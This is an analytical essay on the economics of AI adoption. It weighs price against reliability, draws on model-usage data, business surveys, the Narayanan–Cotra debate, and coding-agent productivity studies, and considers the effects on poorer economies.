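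The case for the trailing edge is strongest while AI is expensive compared with people, because each fall in price then makes AI worth using for more jobs. Lower prices also make AI worth using for tasks too trivial to pay a person to do, such as translating every customer review, provided nobody has to check the output.

Once AI is cheap, further price cuts matter much less. Redwood Research estimates that an attempt costs 3% of the wage for tasks at the limit of the best models' ability, or $1.80 in this example. At a 50% success rate, making the AI free would save only $1.80 per job, while raising the success rate to 80% would save $18.

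Reliability matters even more if the accountant misses some mistakes. Suppose the accountant misses one failed job in 20, and each miss costs the firm $5,000. With an 80% success rate, this adds about $50 to the expected cost of each job, enough to rule out even a free AI. With a 99% success rate, it adds about $2.50.

### When only the best will do

Some work is worthless below a certain quality, no matter how much of it a cheap model produces. For example, a mathematical proof with a gap in it doesn't prove the theorem. Cheap models can still help if checking is easy, because users can make many attempts and keep the one that works.

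A few results from the best AI could also matter more than many routine tasks. Saving $20 on each of a million tasks yields $20 million, while one successful drug can earn billions. A company looking for such a drug would pay a thousand times more for a model with a much better chance of finding it.

Competition gives buyers another reason to want the best AI. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, discussed AI-run companies with Ajeya Cotra, then an adviser at Open Philanthropy, in the 2025 conversation *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* He asked how an AI could give one company an advantage if every rival could use a copy of it. He was questioning whether "running a successful company" is a well-defined ability, but his question also implies that a company hoping to beat its rivals with AI needs a better model than they have, or a better way of using the same one.

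### What buyers choose

In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) studied which models app developers and businesses pay to use. They mainly used data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can access hundreds of models, and checked many of the results against data from Microsoft's Azure cloud. The price of matching the best models of 2023 had fallen about a thousandfold, but the average price buyers paid per token had stayed roughly constant because buyers had mostly used the savings to move to better models. According to a later version of the study, quoted in the German newsletter article *LLMs werden radikal billiger*, the median token went to a model scoring 0.30 on an intelligence index in January 2025 and 0.44 by the end of the year.

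Most usage was still of models well below the frontier. Programmers used models close to the best available, while much weaker ones dominated translation and role-play. When all tokens were ranked by the intelligence of the model used, even the model at the 90th percentile was well short of the best. For many purposes, the best model evidently wasn't worth its extra cost.

Low prices weren't enough to win most of the market either. Open models cost about 90% less than closed models with similar test scores but consistently accounted for less than 30% of the tokens. If that price difference applied to all usage, a 30% share of tokens would be about 4% of spending. The two kinds of model may differ in ways that test scores don't measure, and some buyers may care more about a supplier's reliability or data policies than its prices.

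Anthropic's new Sonnet models mainly replaced older Sonnets as customers upgraded. Google's Gemini Flash 2.0 and xAI's Grok Code Fast 1, both built to be fast and cheap, became popular without immediately reducing the use of other models. This suggests that better models improve existing uses while cheaper ones create new ones, though two examples are not much evidence.

Demirer and colleagues also estimated that when one seller of a model cut its price by 10%, that seller's usage rose by slightly more than 10%. Some of the increase came from buyers switching from other sellers, so total demand probably rose by less. But the estimate uses day-to-day price changes, and firms can't redesign their work around cheaper AI in a day. Demand could respond much more strongly over several years.

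The data also overrepresent start-ups and programmers. Programming accounted for nearly half of recent OpenRouter usage, so the data probably overstate the economy's demand for frontier models.

### Do organisations set the pace?

Narayanan thinks the outside world limits how fast AI can develop. An AI has to learn to handle unusual cases, and he expects much of that learning to happen inside organisations doing real work. Collecting this experience takes time, and few customers want to put up with an AI's expensive mistakes while it learns.

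Cotra asked him whether he would change his mind if a small team built an agent that was reliable enough to plan a wedding but too slow and expensive to sell. He said this would be "super convincing", because he didn't expect cost barriers to last long. But he had seen nothing to suggest that more computation alone could make agents reliable. He also thought their unreliability explained why AI research assistants were more useful than shopping agents, since a flawed report does less harm than a wrong purchase.

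Organisations also add delays. If the AI in the accounting example saves $10 a job and the firm does a thousand such jobs a year, a $50,000 reorganisation takes five years to pay for itself. Medicine and law also have rules that can keep people in charge even when AI can do the work. In a 2023 survey reported by Sarma and colleagues, AI researchers' median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, but their median for the full automation of labour was 2116. If AI keeps getting cheaper at anything like the recent rate, price can't explain most of that 69-year gap. Question wording may explain some of it, since it can shift answers by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same.

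Cotra objected that AI might learn general skills from games, code and simulations, and then need far less experience of each real job. For example, 10 million practice runs on video games might reduce the real-world examples needed to train a lawyer from 10 million to 10,000. She also thought AI might be unreliable because it lacks one or two abilities, such as noticing and correcting its own errors. If it reached human level at those, it could become more reliable in many jobs at once.

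AI companies might also focus on using AI for AI research and put little effort into products. AI would then have little effect on the wider economy until the companies released something far more capable. Narayanan thought this unlikely because he expected much of the learning to require deployment. He also thought the companies had already needed to put much more effort into products than they had hoped. He said he would change his views substantially if their internal records showed that they were giving AI broad authority over staff, purchases and money.

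Cotra's last objection is that "impact" can mean either the automation of every job or the first explosive effects. Automating every job has to wait for the most cautious hospitals and law firms, but the explosive effects could start in one place where AI works extremely well and nobody slows it down, and people who use AI to cause harm wouldn't wait for regulators. Narayanan's speed limit is therefore a better argument about how long full automation will take than about when AI could first have drastic effects.

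The rapid spread of coding agents since that conversation supports parts of both views. Some agents now do long stretches of useful work with little supervision, as Cotra thought possible. But software is unusually easy to practise on and test, so their success is weaker evidence of how agents would do in jobs where mistakes are expensive or take months to discover.

### What the surveys measure

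The U.S. Census Bureau sends its Business Trends and Outlook Survey to about 200,000 American businesses every two weeks, asking whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. Willison's *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026) explains that the Bureau broadened the question in November 2025, from AI used in "producing goods or services" to AI used in any business function, so the older figures aren't comparable. Under the new wording, Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* shows adoption rising from 17.3% of businesses in early November 2025 to 24.6% by early October 2026. That is slightly above the 20% to 23% of businesses surveyed between December and May that expected to be using AI within six months, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

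These percentages count every business equally, regardless of size. Among businesses with at least 250 employees, Willison's average of the latest six surveys is 40.7%. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, finds that weighting firms by employment raises the share from 18% to 32%. Neither measure shows how much a business uses AI.

Other surveys find more adoption but little effect so far. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 69% of the firms used AI, but nine in ten executives reported no effect on their firm's employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives used AI for an average of only an hour and a half a week. They expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, which is far too little to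 count as a takeoff.

The consultancy McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in May and June 2026 for *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken et al., 2026). While 80% of respondents thought AI had made them more productive, only 37% attributed any of their organisation's operating profit to AI, about the same share as a year earlier. The benefits could still have grown, because an organisation whose gains doubled would count the same in both years. All these figures rely on the respondents' own judgements.

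The McKinsey results give some support to the view that organisations set the pace. A small group of respondents attributed at least 5% of profits to AI and described its value as significant. Nearly three quarters of them said their organisations had fundamentally redesigned workflows, compared with a quarter of the others. The redesigns may have caused the gains, but better-run companies may be more likely both to redesign workflows and to profit from AI.

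About one respondent in five said that operating costs had limited their organisation's use of AI. The heavy users with the largest gains, a group of only 92, reported this problem with coding agents about three times as often as the rest. Tinkoff and colleagues explain that programming and complex reasoning benefit most from frontier models, and that token use has grown faster than token prices have fallen. The trailing edge therefore still matters, especially for companies that have found a valuable use for frontier models.

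Price is a much smaller obstacle for small businesses that need only a chatbot. In August 2026, Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 owners who had completed its business training programme. The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses* (2026) reports that 73% of AI users used free tools or spent less than $100 a month. Yet only 18% of AI users had fully integrated it into their core operations, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026). Owners who have completed such a programme probably adopt AI sooner than others, so the average small business has probably integrated it even less.

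### From code to finished software

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI coding tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, then compared their later activity. With autocomplete and two kinds of coding agent, developers recorded 180% more commits (saved batches of changes) and worked on 50% more projects, but published only 30% more releases.

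The likely explanation is that people still have to review the code, combine it and prepare it for release. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that extra code is a poor substitute for human work at the later stages. A simplified version with one stage and equal weights shows why this matters:

output = (½ × code^(−3) + ½ × human effort^(−3))^(−1/3).

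All three quantities start at 1. If the amount of code rises to 2.8, output rises by 24%. With unlimited code, output would rise by only 26%, so cheaper code generation would add almost nothing more. If a better model also halved the human effort needed for each release, output would reach 2.3 times its original level.

The number of new apps has grown since mid-2025 in most of the four marketplaces studied, but total use of new apps in their first three months hasn't risen in any of them. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find them. The data also leave out software that companies build for themselves. That omission could be large, since 32% of McKinsey's respondents said their organisation had decided against buying at least one product or feature because it could build its own with coding agents.

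### Why revenue has grown faster than adoption

Anthropic's annualized revenue more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026, while the share of American businesses using AI, as measured by the Census Bureau, stayed between 17% and 20% from December to May. New adopters among American businesses therefore can't explain most of the growth. Existing customers must have spent much more, or Anthropic must have gained customers from competitors, from abroad or among individuals. The Census figure would miss higher spending by existing customers, because a company that replaces one chatbot subscription with hundreds of coding agents still counts as one adopter.

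Spending has also risen across the economy, but more slowly. The Atlanta Fed (2026) found that firms spent $1,358 per employee on AI in 2025 and planned to spend $2,068 in 2026, an increase of about 50%. It estimates that American private firms planned to spend $280 billion in total. In a podcast interview (*Full Transcript*), the technology analyst Azeem Azhar put spending on generative AI outside China at $110 billion in the year to June 2026.

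Azhar's figure is only about 0.1% of world output. Even if buyers gained twice what they paid, the gain would be hard to see in economic statistics. AI revenue is also a cost to buyers, who may spend a year or more learning to use AI before it raises their profits.

Revenue can exaggerate the importance of the best models, because cheap AI earns little however useful it is. If the price of a translation falls a hundredfold and people translate ten times as much, the seller's revenue falls by 90% while the users are better off. Rapid revenue growth shows that customers will pay for better AI, but revenue leaves out much of the benefit from AI that has become almost free.

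### Could poorer economies fall further behind?

Firms in low-wage countries have less reason to automate. In the accounting example, an AI with an 80% success rate is worth using at any price below $38. If the accountant cost $6 an hour instead of $60, the limit would be $3.80. These firms would have to wait for the price to fall another tenfold, which would take 12 to 17 months if it fell five- to tenfold a year. A robot whose cost halved every three years would take ten years to become ten times cheaper.

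Even a constant delay can widen the income gap if growth speeds up at the frontier. Suppose a richer country starts growing at 10% a year, while a poorer one grows at 4% until it adopts the same technology and then also grows at 10%. A ten-year delay increases the ratio between their incomes by 75%, while a 17-month delay increases it by only about 8%. The speed of the trailing edge therefore affects how far poorer countries fall behind, as well as when they start to benefit.

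The delay could be longer than we would expect from wages alone. Poorer countries often have expensive credit and unreliable electricity. Credit could become even more expensive if investors moved their money to fast-growing rich economies. More of poorer countries' work is also physical, and robots may take longer than software to become cheap. But if AI automated office work and left physical work to people, countries that export farm goods, minerals or manufactures could gain as richer customers bought more from them. They would lose those gains if robots became cheap enough to replace their workers too.
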